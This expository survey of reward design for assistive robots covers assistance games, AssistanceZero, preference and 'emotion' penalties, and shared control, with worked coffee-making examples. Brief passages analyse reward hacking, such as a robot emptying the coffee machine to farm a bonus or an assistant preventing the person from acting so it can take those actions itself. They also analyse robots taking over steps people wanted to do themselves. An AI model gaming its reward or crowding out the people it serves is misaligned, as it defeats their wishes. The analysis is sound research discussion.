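# Reward design for assistive agents: individual preferences during help, and the unclear line between assisting and replacing

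## What an assistive agent is and what its reward function does

An assistive agent is a robot or software system that acts in the same environment as a person to help them. Examples include a robot arm that brings a spoon to someone's mouth and a program that steadies a cursor for someone whose hand shakes. Many assistive agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, a rule called the reward function scores what happens, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to raise its scores. Depending on what the reward function scored highly during training, the same robot arm may wait, do only the step the person cannot manage, or do the whole job.

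### States, actions, policies and rewards

An assistive robot might help a person with a weak grip make coffee. The robot is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. The state describes the situation at one moment, such as the jar being shut and the coffee machine being empty. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as opening the jar or waiting. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) allow the rule either to pick a single action or to assign probabilities to several. After each action the environment moves to a new state, sometimes by chance, since the same twist may open a lid one day and fail the next.

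At every step the agent also receives a reward, a single number that the reward function calculates from the state and the action. The people who write the function choose what counts. For a simulated arm-scratching task, *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a robot for bringing its tool to a target on the arm, pressing with a force of 3 newtons (about the weight of a 300-gram object) and moving the tool at 0.1 metres per second. The scratching part of the reward applies only when the tool is close to the target. The reward doesn't measure whether an itch has stopped, so the robot is trained only on position, force and speed as proxies for relief.

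One reward describes one step, whereas training aims at the return, the total over the whole task. Designers can make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive three steps from now add 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and a robot would gain nothing by opening a jar if the coffee comes two steps later. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a factor below 1 keeps the total finite in a task that never ends (as long as the rewards themselves are bounded), and that designers commonly choose a value close to 1. For a task that lasts a few minutes, γ = 1 does no harm.

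The same policy can produce different returns on different runs by chance, so training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probability. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. An open jar brings no reward by itself, but it can have a high value because coffee usually follows. Together, the states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, reward function and discount factor make up a Markov decision process.

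### Training with a human model

A Markov decision process has a single agent, so when a person is also in the kitchen, the person's behaviour becomes part of the robot's environment. If the robot waits, for example, the machine fills up only if the person fills it. A robot that learns by trial and error therefore needs a great deal of practice with a person. In *Assistive Gym*, an earlier simulator for robots that feed, bathe or dress people, Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) trained each robot policy on 50,000 trials of 20 seconds, or about eleven and a half days without a pause. No volunteer could reasonably sit through that with a robot that has not yet learned how hard to press. Designers instead use a human model, which is a simulated person for training or testing an assistive agent.

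A human model needs a body, some limits and a policy of its own. The body and the limits are fairly easy to specify. In *Assistive Gym*, the program randomly gives the simulated person one of three impairments: a tremor of up to 20 degrees, joint strength as low as a quarter of normal, or a range of motion as small as half of normal.

The simulated person's policy is harder to choose, and it changes the results a lot. Erickson and colleagues first had the simulated person hold still, so the robot did all the work. They then trained the person and the robot together, each with its own policy but with a shared reward function. For the best-scoring robot on each task, success rose from 24% to 81% in bed bathing and from 26% to 89% in dressing, and the average gain over five tasks was 30.4 percentage points. The simulated person had learned, for example, to turn an arm so that the robot could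 reach an itch on its underside. The researchers left a sixth task, lifting the person's arm back onto the bed, out of the second round because the simulated person could often do it without the robot. So whether a robot seems necessary for a task can depend on what its designers let the simulated person do.

Training two policies together has a drawback. The pair can settle into habits that work only between the two of them, much as two people who always carry furniture together stop saying which way they will turn. Hinckeldey and colleagues deal with this in stages:

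1. They train robots and simulated people together, again with a shared reward, while varying the person's preferences (610 combinations) and disabilities (seven combinations).
2. They throw away the robots and keep the people, which leaves 630 simulated partners for each task.
3. They train a new robot with some of these partners. The partners' policies stay fixed, so only the robot learns.
4. They test the robot with partners it has never met.

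Robots trained in this way did worse with unfamiliar partners who had new combinations of preferences. The gap shrank considerably when the partners in training and testing resembled each other. The test was mild, though, because every partner in it had learned to cooperate with some robot for a shared reward. A person at home has had no such training and may ignore the robot, get in its way or decide halfway through to do the job alone, so a good score with human models is only weak evidence of how a robot will do with people.

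The shared reward also means that the simulated person's wishes are exactly those a designer wrote into the reward function. If the designer left a wish out, no amount of training will reveal it.

### Outcome, manner and participation preferences

People can have three kinds of preferences about help. An outcome preference is about the result, such as wanting coffee rather than tea. A manner preference is about how the agent helps, such as wanting the spoon to come slowly when one needs help with eating. A participation preference is about which parts of an activity to do or decide oneself. For example, someone with stiff fingers may want to button their own shirt, although a helper would finish sooner. An agent can satisfy the first two preferences and ignore the third. A robot might gently serve someone the coffee they wanted and still annoy them, because making it was the part they liked.

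A reward function can often score an outcome preference from the final state alone. A manner preference concerns what happens along the way, and simulators have handled such preferences for years. The preference part of the reward in *Assistive Gym* consists of seven penalties, including penalties for fast movement, for forces above 10 newtons near the target and for spilled food. In *Assistax*, the preference part covers force, speed and the number of separate touches. Each simulated person can have a different preferred range of force and speed and can care more about one than the other.

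All of these terms describe the robot's motion, its touch or the mess it makes. None of them depends on whether the robot or the person did a given step, which is what a participation preference is about. An open jar looks the same whoever opened it, so a reward function whose only input is a description of the jar gives the same reward in both cases. It would also need a record of who did what and some indication of whether this person minded.

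In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention several reasons a person might mind a robot doing everything for them: losing the chance to practise and learn, the sense of getting better at something, and self-esteem. Erickson and colleagues likewise expect that a person who can move a little may prefer helping the robot to holding still. They explain this partly by the person's benefit when the assistance works, which makes the wish look more like an outcome preference, where the person joins in for the sake of the result. Wanting the result and enjoying the work can produce the same behaviour, but once the robot is good enough to manage alone, only a person who enjoyed the work loses something by sitting back.

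In *Assistax*, the simulated person's preferences are part of what the robot observes. In a real home, the robot would have to learn them, and they may change within a day. Theorists study this situation as an assistance game, in which the person and the agent share one reward but only the person knows what it is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also allows the private preference to differ from one round to the next.

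### Three ways to help with a cup of coffee

A kitchen task with fixed details makes reward functions easier to compare. A person with a weak grip makes coffee in three steps, in a fixed order: open the jar, fill the machine, press start. The person takes 2 minutes per step and succeeds in opening the jar with probability 0.2. A failed attempt also takes 2 minutes and ends the task without coffee. The person never fails at the other two steps. The robot takes 1 minute per step and never fails. Only one of them works at a time. Finished coffee is worth 10 points, each minute subtracts 1 point whoever is working, and the discount factor is 1.

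The state here is how far the task has got: jar shut, jar open, machine full, coffee ready, or task failed. In each of the first three states, the robot can do the next step or wait and let the person do it. The three policies considered here are based on a figure by Cao and colleagues, but the numbers are made up for the arithmetic.

| Helper | Opens the jar | Fills the machine | Presses start |
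|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | person | person | person |
| Takeover | robot | robot | robot |
| Bottleneck help | robot | person | person |

The idle helper waits in every state. The second helper does the next step in every state. This counts as takeover because it includes two steps that the person could have done and may have wanted to do. The third helper opens the jar and then waits, which is bottleneck help because it does only the step that stops the person from finishing.

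The points in this example cover an outcome preference and a dislike of waiting, but not a manner preference or a wish to take part. Two people could agree with every number and still want different help. One might be late for work, while the other is recovering from a hand injury and regards filling the machine as exercise. The same person might also want different help on different days. The problem is how to design a reward function that reflects one person's wishes while the robot is helping, when it must infer those wishes from the person's actions and they may change along the way.

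The example also makes the boundary between the helpers look sharper than it would be in most kitchens. The jar is an obvious bottleneck when the person's success rate is 0.2, but at 0.8 it is much less clear whether a robot that reaches for the lid is helping or interfering. Filling the machine raises the same doubt, because the person always succeeds but takes twice as long as the robot. These cases leave open whether there is a line between aiding a person and replacing that person's effort, and whether any measure of help could locate it.

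## Rewarding only the finished task

The simplest reward for an assistive agent is based on the result. If the task is to make coffee, the agent earns points when the coffee is ready and perhaps loses some for each minute it takes, regardless of who does the work. The agent must still learn which result this particular person wants, and assistance games are the standard model of how it can do so while helping.

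### The assistance game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions for the person, written aᴴ, and another for the agent, written aᴿ;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, which encode the person's goal, such as the drink they want or the plan of a house;
- one reward function for both players, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), whose value depends on the state, both actions and the goal;
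- the probability of each starting state and goal, and of each move from one state to the next;
- a discount factor γ.

Chance picks θ at the start, and only the person learns what it is. The person's policy can use the state and θ. The agent's policy can use only the history, meaning the states and actions so far, because the person's actions are its evidence about θ. A pair of policies then has the joint return

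J = E[ R(s₁, a₁ᴴ, a₁ᴿ; θ) + γR(s₂, a₂ᴴ, a₂ᴿ; θ) + γ²R(s₃, a₃ᴴ, a₃ᴿ; θ) + … ]

where E is the average over goals, starting states and everything else that depends on chance.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied nearly the same model, which they called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person and the assistant take turns, the person has one of a finite set of goals (a dish to cook, say, or a folder to open), and the assistant always has the option of doing nothing. All rewards are counted from the person's point of view. Their earlier paper of the same title described the aim as minimising the overall cost. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a person who plans around the assistant, since someone who knows a robot is watching may act partly to teach it.

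### Helping before the goal is clear

Designers often fix the person's policy, for instance by using a human model whose training has ended, and look for the agent policy that gives the highest joint return with it, called the best response. The person then counts as part of the environment again, and θ is the only thing the agent doesn't know. The agent's task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a Markov decision process where the agent can see only part of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the proof of this equivalence to Shah and colleagues (*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, 2020). To act well, the agent keeps a belief, a probability for every possible goal, and revises it whenever the person does something that is more likely under one goal than under another.

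Suppose the kitchen also has a jar of tea, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 that the person wants coffee. The right drink earns 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing, each minute subtracts 1 point, and either drink takes the robot 3 minutes to make. If the robot starts on coffee immediately, its expected return is 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4. If it first waits a minute and sees which jar the person reaches for, it makes the right drink and its return is 10 − 4 = 6. Waiting is better than starting on coffee if the initial probability of coffee is below 0.9, and at 0.9 both choices give 6.

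In an assistance game, the robot learns what the person wants while it helps, so it can wait for evidence, ask, or begin with a step that is useful whatever the person wants. A robot that learns a reward first and acts on it later doesn't have these options. It would collect its evidence, settle on its best estimate, such as that the person wants coffee, and start making it.

The person can behave differently too. Inverse reinforcement learning, the classic way to learn a reward by watching someone, assumes that the person acts as though alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who acts this way can leave the pair with a worse result than they could have achieved. Holding up the tea jar for the robot to see doesn't make the tea, but it can keep the pair from making the wrong drink.

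The robot in this example, though, waits only because it doesn't yet know which drink to make. Once it knows, it makes the drink by itself, and nothing in the calculation favors leaving a step to the person.

Uncertainty about the goal also makes the best response hard to compute. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists expect the worst cases to take impractically long. The cases in the proof are rather strange, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information.

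Fern and colleagues therefore also studied a simpler model, in which each of the person's actions has a matching helper action. If the helper action serves the person's goal, the person has to accept it and gets a bonus of 1. If not, the person carries on without penalty. A policy that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well here as an assistant that knows the goal. It falls short by at most the entropy of the goals, which measures the initial uncertainty. When all goals are equally likely, this entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. But the model leaves out anyone who minds when a helper does a useful step for them, such as the person with stiff fingers who wants to button their own shirt.

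*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed for the version with a person who plans. It uses the fact that the person already knows θ, so only the robot has to plan under uncertainty. The same change relaxes the assumption that the person acts rationally.

### Coffee returns with and without a cost on time

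If the robot already knows that the weak-gripped person wants coffee, it only has to decide who does which step. With the idle helper, the person spends 2 minutes on the jar. The task ends there with probability 0.8, for −2 points. With probability 0.2, the person finishes in 6 minutes in total, for 10 − 6 = 4 points. The expected return is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.8. The other two helpers always get the coffee made, so their returns are 10 minus the minutes taken.

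| Helper | Chance of coffee | Expected minutes | Return for coffee alone | Return with 1 point off per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Bottleneck help | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Takeover | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

If a robot is rewarded only for the finished coffee, helping at the bottleneck and taking over the task both earn 10, so which of the two policies it learns would depend on chance details of training.

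A time penalty breaks the tie in favor of takeover. If the agent loses c points per minute, bottleneck help returns 10 − 5c and takeover returns 10 − 3c, so takeover scores higher for any positive c. A discount factor has the same effect, even without an explicit time penalty. With γ = 0.95 per minute, coffee after 3 minutes is worth about 8.6 points and coffee after 5 minutes about 7.7.

Takeover has the highest return here because the robot is faster. If the robot needed 3 minutes per step instead of 1, takeover would return 10 − 9 = 1 and bottleneck help 10 − 7 = 3. The person would keep two steps, but only as long as they did them faster than the robot. A better motor could shift those steps to the robot, even if the person's wishes had not changed.

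### Whether θ can hold a wish to take part

Defenders of assistance games have a good reply. The reward function takes both players' actions as inputs, and θ can encode any preference, including one for taking part. A designer could include a goal such as "coffee, and I fill the machine myself", with points for the steps the person does. The assistant's best response might then be to open the jar and wait. On this view, the coffee example shows a fault in what designers put into θ, and assistance games themselves are neutral between helping and taking over.

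The reply is mathematically correct, but it leaves the whole problem to the designer, because the robot can only choose among the goals the designer has listed. If none of those goals includes a wish to take part, the robot gives that wish a probability of zero from the start, and no evidence can raise it. When the person pushes the robot's hand away from the coffee machine, the robot has to attribute the push to a wish for tea or to clumsiness.

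In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studies this kind of omission in a model where a robot receives orders from a person. If the robot's model of the person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the robot keeps taking inferior actions with some positive probability, however long the two work together. He also gives general conditions under which a system that optimises any fixed, incomplete account of someone's preferences causes arbitrarily large losses. These conditions involve resources needed to satisfy both the included and the omitted preferences. A step in the kitchen is arguably such a resource, since the person and the robot can't both do it.

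Designers tend to choose goals they can check in the finished product. For a coding assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that θ could be a set of tests the code must pass. The test results don't depend on who wrote the code, so θ couldn't represent a programmer's wish to write the interesting function personally.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier games. It is set in the computer game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house from blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The person can see the plan as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant can't. At each step, they can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.

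The plan is θ. The reward depends on d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the present blocks into the plan:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s is the state before both players act and s′ the state afterwards. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The printed formula has the two distances the other way round, which contradicts the researchers' own statement that a correct block earns +1.)

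Both players get the point for a correct block, whoever placed it. The researchers trained the assistant with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so a correct block counts for 1 if it goes up now and about 0.36 if it goes up 20 steps later. The assistant therefore gets a higher return by placing a block it is sure of than by leaving it for the person to place later.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization, a common method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns, but it failed. The shared reward mixed the effects of the assistant's actions with those of the human model, and the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The human model placed or broke about 200 blocks with or without the assistant's help.

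To give the assistant a clearer signal, the researchers then rewarded it only for its own blocks. Even with an additional training signal for choosing the right type of block, it built only about 7% of the house. In a footnote, they warn that such a reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting and then taking those actions itself. With the shared reward, the assistant doesn't gain simply by placing a block before the person does, because the person's correct blocks count just as much. This removes one incentive to take over, but it gives the assistant no reason to leave the person any work.

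AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates guessing the plan from choosing an action:

1. A neural network reads the history and makes four estimates: which assistant actions look promising, how much return to expect, which type of block probably belongs in each place, and what the person will probably do next.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to try out many continuations. In each one it picks an assistant action, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and averages the reward over the plans that still seem possible.
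3. The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.
4. After a batch of play, training moves the network's suggestions towards the results of the search, and its predictions towards the real plans, human actions and returns.

The method needs a human model that builds the way people do. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight human models. After three minutes, two models trained purely to maximise reward had built about 80% of the house, while real people had built 25%. The assistants trained with these two models did worst. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recorded people with tree search. It had built 26% of the house after three minutes and 91% after twenty, compared with 95% for people after twenty.

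On its own, this human model took 245 placing and breaking actions and finished 90% of the house on average. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions and finished 93%, and the assistant built about 26% of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, the human model took 241 actions, and the assistant built about 3%.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. Nobody told them which helper they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When the person broke one or two wrong blocks,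 it broke other wrong ones too.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn one person's preferred outcome during the work, but weaker evidence about the right division of work, because the researchers count fewer human actions as better help. The count falls by the same amount whether the assistant digs the foundation or builds the part of the roof that the person was looking forward to. Participants were copying a set house for a $20 gift card, so they may have been glad to place fewer blocks, but someone playing Minecraft for fun might not be. The helpfulness ratings add the participants' own judgement, but a person can find an assistant useful and still wish it had left them more to do.

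Laidlaw and colleagues write that an assistant should complement the user's actions instead of merely predicting or replacing them. But the assistant's share of 26% is probably due more to not knowing the plan than to holding back. Even the method that failed as an assistant could easily build a house when it knew the plan. An assistant that could read the blueprint would get the most reward by building as much and as fast as possible.

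### A guarantee for repeated help

The Minecraft results hold for certain houses and certain people, with no proof that they extend further. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* offers a proof for a simpler setting with T short rounds. In each round, the person observes their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant also learns the reward, so using this method in a home would require something to score every round.

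The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward that the two actually earned)

The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over all T rounds, and multiplying its earnings by the fraction α makes the target easier to reach. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the researchers give algorithms whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithms and factors for the number of actions. If the person and assistant agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the rate improves to T^(1/2). Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the two earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. After 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(1/2) is 100, or 0.1 and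 0.01 per round, before the other factors, which can be large.

The guarantee stops at 63% because the best pair of policies is hard to find. Even with ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs. The researchers avoid searching through them by treating an assistant policy as a list with one response for each human action. A new response helps only with preferences that the existing responses serve badly, so it adds less to a longer list than to a shorter one. Efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. The researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share here unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are equal.

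The theorem also makes demanding assumptions about the person. They must know their preference in each round and follow a learning algorithm of their own, which computes policies for both players, plays the person's half, and changes those policies rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Their preferences can vary between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant did earlier. Few people choose their gestures this way, so the theorem is better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how well a household robot would do.

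It also takes the shared reward as given. If that reward depends only on how much coffee is made and how long it takes, the pair can have zero regret even when a fast robot makes all the coffee.

### Reading a single action as a signal

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) look for cases where one human action is enough to determine the goal. They build on *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which studies assistance games where the person has an incentive to act informatively so that the robot becomes more helpful. A person who acts to teach is pedagogic, and a robot that interprets actions as deliberate signals is pragmatic.

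Their example starts with one block on top of another. The finished shape is either one called L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or another that needs two at the side. The person places a block, and then the robot does. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1, whoever places it.

Suppose that the robot gives the two-sided shape a probability of 0.2 at the start and that the person wants this shape. The person places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people act as though alone. It reasons that someone who wants the two-sided shape will always begin at the side, while someone who wants L will do so half the time. By Bayes' rule the probability of the two-sided shape rises to

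0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

which is still below one half, so the robot places its block on top and completes L. A first block on top wouldn't help the person either, because the robot would then add one at the side and complete L again. Whenever the starting probability is below 1/3, the person has no way to get the two-sided shape. Making the person more rational doesn't help, because the side block is a perfectly sensible start for both shapes.

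The pragmatic robot adds one round of reasoning. It models a person who knows how the literal robot would respond, including that it occasionally slips and places its block in the less promising spot. Slips are more common after a side block because the literal robot is less sure then. A person who wants L therefore starts on top to avoid a slip, while one who wants the two-sided shape starts at the side because only a slip can produce it. Since each first move now corresponds to only one goal, the pragmatic robot treats the side block as certain evidence of the two-sided shape.

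Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if every goal has its own signalling actions and the person loses nothing by signalling. The computation is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, far less than general planning under uncertainty requires. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who anticipates how a literal robot would react, and they tested the result only with calculations for the block example, without human participants.

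Some researchers worry that a pragmatic robot does badly with people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot is still more responsive to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. Their own example suggests that the worry is serious. Suppose that 80% of people want L, as the robot expects, and that nobody considers the robot when placing their first block. Half of those who want L start at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape, so it fails 40% of all people. The literal robot always builds L, so it fails only the 20% who want the other shape. When people do signal, the pragmatic robot never fails, while the literal robot still fails 20%. Hadfield-Menell found the same weakness in a different model, where a person's actions serve only as messages to the robot. The person and robot can do as well as possible if they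 use the same code, but arbitrarily badly if they don't.

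## Adding rewards for how help is given and penalties for interfering

If a robot's reward counts only finished coffee and minutes, the robot takes over whenever it is faster than the person. Designers can change this by adding terms to the reward:

R = R_task + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

R_task is the reward for the result, each other R scores another feature of the help, and each λ is a weight the designer picks. The weights determine how much roughness or interference a faster result can make up for.

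### Force, speed and spills

In *Assistive Gym*, every simulated person has the same exchange rates. At each step the simulator multiplies its seven penalties by fixed weights and subtracts the total from the task reward, leaving out any penalty that has no bearing on the task. The weights are:

- 1 for spilling food or water on the person, and for food or water that enters the mouth too fast;
- 0.25 for the speed of the robot's hand;
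- 0.05 for force above 10 newtons near the target;
- 0.01 for force elsewhere on the body, for the pull of cloth and for pressure from large tools.

One unit of spilling therefore carries the same penalty as 100 units of force away from the target. Someone who bruises easily might think this penalizes force far too little.

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) used the same simulator but gave their simulated users different preference weights. The weight on high force ranged from 0.005 to 5 and the weight on spilled food from 0.1 to 10, so one user hardly minded force but hated spills, while another minded force most. The robot received only the task reward, so it had to estimate the weights from recorded behaviour and add the estimated preference reward to the task reward.

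In the feeding task, this robot succeeded every time and earned users an average total of 118.7 points, while a robot with standard training succeeded 98.8% of the time and earned them 109.1. Most of the gain in points came from a second module, which predicts the person's next movements and raised the total to 118.2 on its own. Estimating the weights mainly made the robot gentler, cutting the penalty for high force from 4.6 to 0.3. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives the penalty for the robot with standard training as 4.6 in one place and 18.6 in another. The estimate develops over about 12 hours of training with simulated people, so a robot that adapts to someone over a single meal would have to be much quicker.

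Hinckeldey and colleagues score speed and force against each simulated person's preferred range. By default, the person likes the robot's hand to move at 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second and to press with 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. Inside the range the robot gets the full score of 1. Outside it, the score is

exp(−(x − c)² / 2h²)

where x is the actual speed or force, c the middle of the range and h half its width. At 4.5 newtons, for example, the default person gives a score of about 0.14. Each new touch after the first costs a little as well, which discourages poking.

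They then scale these terms so that the highest possible preference reward always equals a fixed budget, which they say is 40 to 50% of the maximum reward per step. The maxima they list for a whole episode only partly match this. The budget is half of the total in scratching and bed bathing, but about 29% in the other three tasks, where it is 40% of the task reward alone.

A fixed budget for preferences keeps them from being negligible next to a large task reward or outweighing a small one, but it also makes every simulated person care equally about how help is given overall. Someone who cares more about force has to care less about something else, and no one can have only weak preferences.

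Adding the preference reward made no meaningful difference to how well robots and simulated people did when they had trained together. The researchers also trained the robot with the five partners who put the most weight on speed and tested it with the other 625. Performance dropped with these unfamiliar partners, and the drop came almost entirely from the preference part of the reward.

The researchers chose these five partners to make the test hard, but the robot could observe each partner's preferences, so it had the information it needed. Five people who all cared most about speed probably gave it little reason to learn what the other numbers meant. Telling a robot someone's preferences is therefore not enough if its training never made that information useful.

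Even a robot that handled every partner perfectly could do the whole job itself, as long as it did so slowly and gently.

### A penalty for help that the person did not need

Cao and colleagues add a term meant to represent how a person feels about being helped:

R = R_goal + λR_emotion

The helper earns 20 points for each of the person's goals that it completes, such as putting the mug in the coffee machine. If the person could have completed that goal alone, the helper receives a penalty, R_emotion, of −30. It also loses 0.12 points for each step, 0.5 for an impossible action, and 20 for an unfinished task.

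With λ = 1, completing a goal that the person could have managed earns 20 − 30 = −10 points, so the helper scores higher by leaving it alone. Saving time can't make up for this loss, because an episode lasts at most 30 steps, which deduct 3.6 points in total. The reward and the penalty cancel out at λ = 2/3.

The emotional term contains no information about emotions. Its value is always −30, and people differ only in which goals trigger it. Two people with equally strong hands get the same treatment, even if one loves making coffee and the other would be glad not to.

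The trigger depends on six capabilities, each scored from 0 to 1: how high the person can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open things, close things, switch them on and switch them off. For the last four, the person normally fails if the value is below 0.5 and succeeds if it is higher. The benchmark therefore doesn't simulate people who can open the microwave only slowly or one time in five.

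The helper can't observe the person's capabilities or current goal, so it infers both together. This makes sense because someone standing in front of a closed microwave may be unable to open it or may want something else. To make these inferences, the researchers first trained a neural network on about 60,000 short recordings of simulated people, and it reached 83.6% accuracy. They then used what the network had learned to train the helper's policy in 20 simulated kitchens.

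This second stage needed two phases, a long one with λ = 0 and a shorter one with λ = 1. When the researchers used λ = 1 from the start, the helper finished only 18% of tasks. An untrained helper penalized for unwanted help probably learns to do very little before it learns anything useful. Qin and colleagues take a similar precaution by weighting the estimated preferences by the robot's latest success rate.

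Cao and colleagues evaluate the result with two new measures. Helping necessity is the share of the helper's completed goals that the person could not have completed alone, counted only if the whole task succeeds. Helping rate is how often the helper helps when the person needs it. A helper that takes over everything should have a high helping rate and low helping necessity. The tests used ten new kitchens and 14 combinations of task and capability.

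| Helper | Tasks finished | Helping necessity | Helping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Language model (GPT-3.5) | 34.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| λ = 1 from the start | 18.1% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| λ = 0 in both phases | 48.8% | 45.5% | 49.6% |
| λ = 0, then λ = 1 | 48.3% | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Tree search that knows the goal | 59.3% | 61.0% | 67.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the two helpers with the same two training phases. Adding the emotional term had the effect the researchers intended, but a small one: it raised helping necessity by 4.3 percentage points and left the success rate almost unchanged. The tree search had no emotional term, but it had the highest helping necessity because it knew the person's goal. This suggests that much of the unneeded help came from misreading what the person was doing.

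The necessity figures warrant some caution because they don't all fit the printed formula. Under that formula, a failed task contributes zero, so necessity can't exceed the share of tasks finished. It does in several rows, so the researchers must have calculated it another way.

The tests also left out the seven combinations in which the person could finish the task alone, so they don't show whether the helper would avoid interfering with such a person, which is where the penalty ought to matter most. Every person in the study was simulated, so it offers no evidence that real people would feel better with this helper.

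### What the person's own steps must be worth

The coffee task shows how large such a term has to be. Suppose the designer keeps the 10 points for coffee and the penalty of 1 point per minute, and adds w points for each step the person completes.

| Helper | Return before the bonus | Steps the person completes | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −0.8 | 0.6 on average | −0.8 + 0.6w |
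| Bottleneck help | 5 | 2 | 5 + 2w |
| Takeover | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Bottleneck help scores higher than takeover when 5 + 2w > 7, that is, when w > 1. Idling always scores lower than bottleneck help, because it earns less without the bonus and leaves the person with fewer completed steps.

The threshold is 1 because the person takes one minute longer per step than the robot, and each minute subtracts 1 point from the reward. If a new motor let the robot do each step in half a minute, the threshold would rise to 1.5, and a robot with w = 1.2 would take over again.

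A single weight also makes the robot switch abruptly from takeover to bottleneck help as w rises past 1. If the robot opens the jar and fills the machine, and the person only presses start, the return is 6 + w. This option is never strictly the best, because takeover returns more when w is below 1, bottleneck help returns more when w is above 1, and all three return 7 when w is exactly 1. Someone who would like to do one step but not two can't get this from an equal bonus per step. The designer would need a separate weight for each step, or a smaller bonus for the second.

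Instead of rewarding the person's steps, the designer could subtract w points for each step the robot takes that the person could have done, as Cao and colleagues do. Takeover then earns 7 − 2w points and bottleneck help earns 5, so the threshold is still 1. But the bonus, unlike the penalty, can be exploited. If the bonus w is above 3, the robot gains by emptying the machine, which takes one minute, so that the person has to refill it, which takes two. Each round adds w − 3 points without any progress toward making coffee.

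Working out how much a particular person values the steps is a separate problem, which a robot would have to solve by watching or asking them.

### Shared control

In the coffee task, the robot and the person take turns. Sometimes they have to act at the same moment through the same device, such as a steering wheel or a joystick. An arrangement that combines their commands into one action is called shared control. The simplest version, policy blending, takes a weighted average:

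action = (1 − β) × person's command + β × machine's command

At β = 0 the person has full control, and at β = 1 the machine does. Averaging their inputs works badly when there are two good options with nothing good in between. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, an even blend steers straight into the obstacle.

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) have the machine estimate the value of each possible action and rule out those that fall too far below the best one. From the rest, it picks the action closest to the person's command, rather than averaging that command with its own choice. The designer sets how much loss of value to tolerate, from none, where the machine always takes the action with the highest estimated value, to unlimited, where it always follows the person's command.

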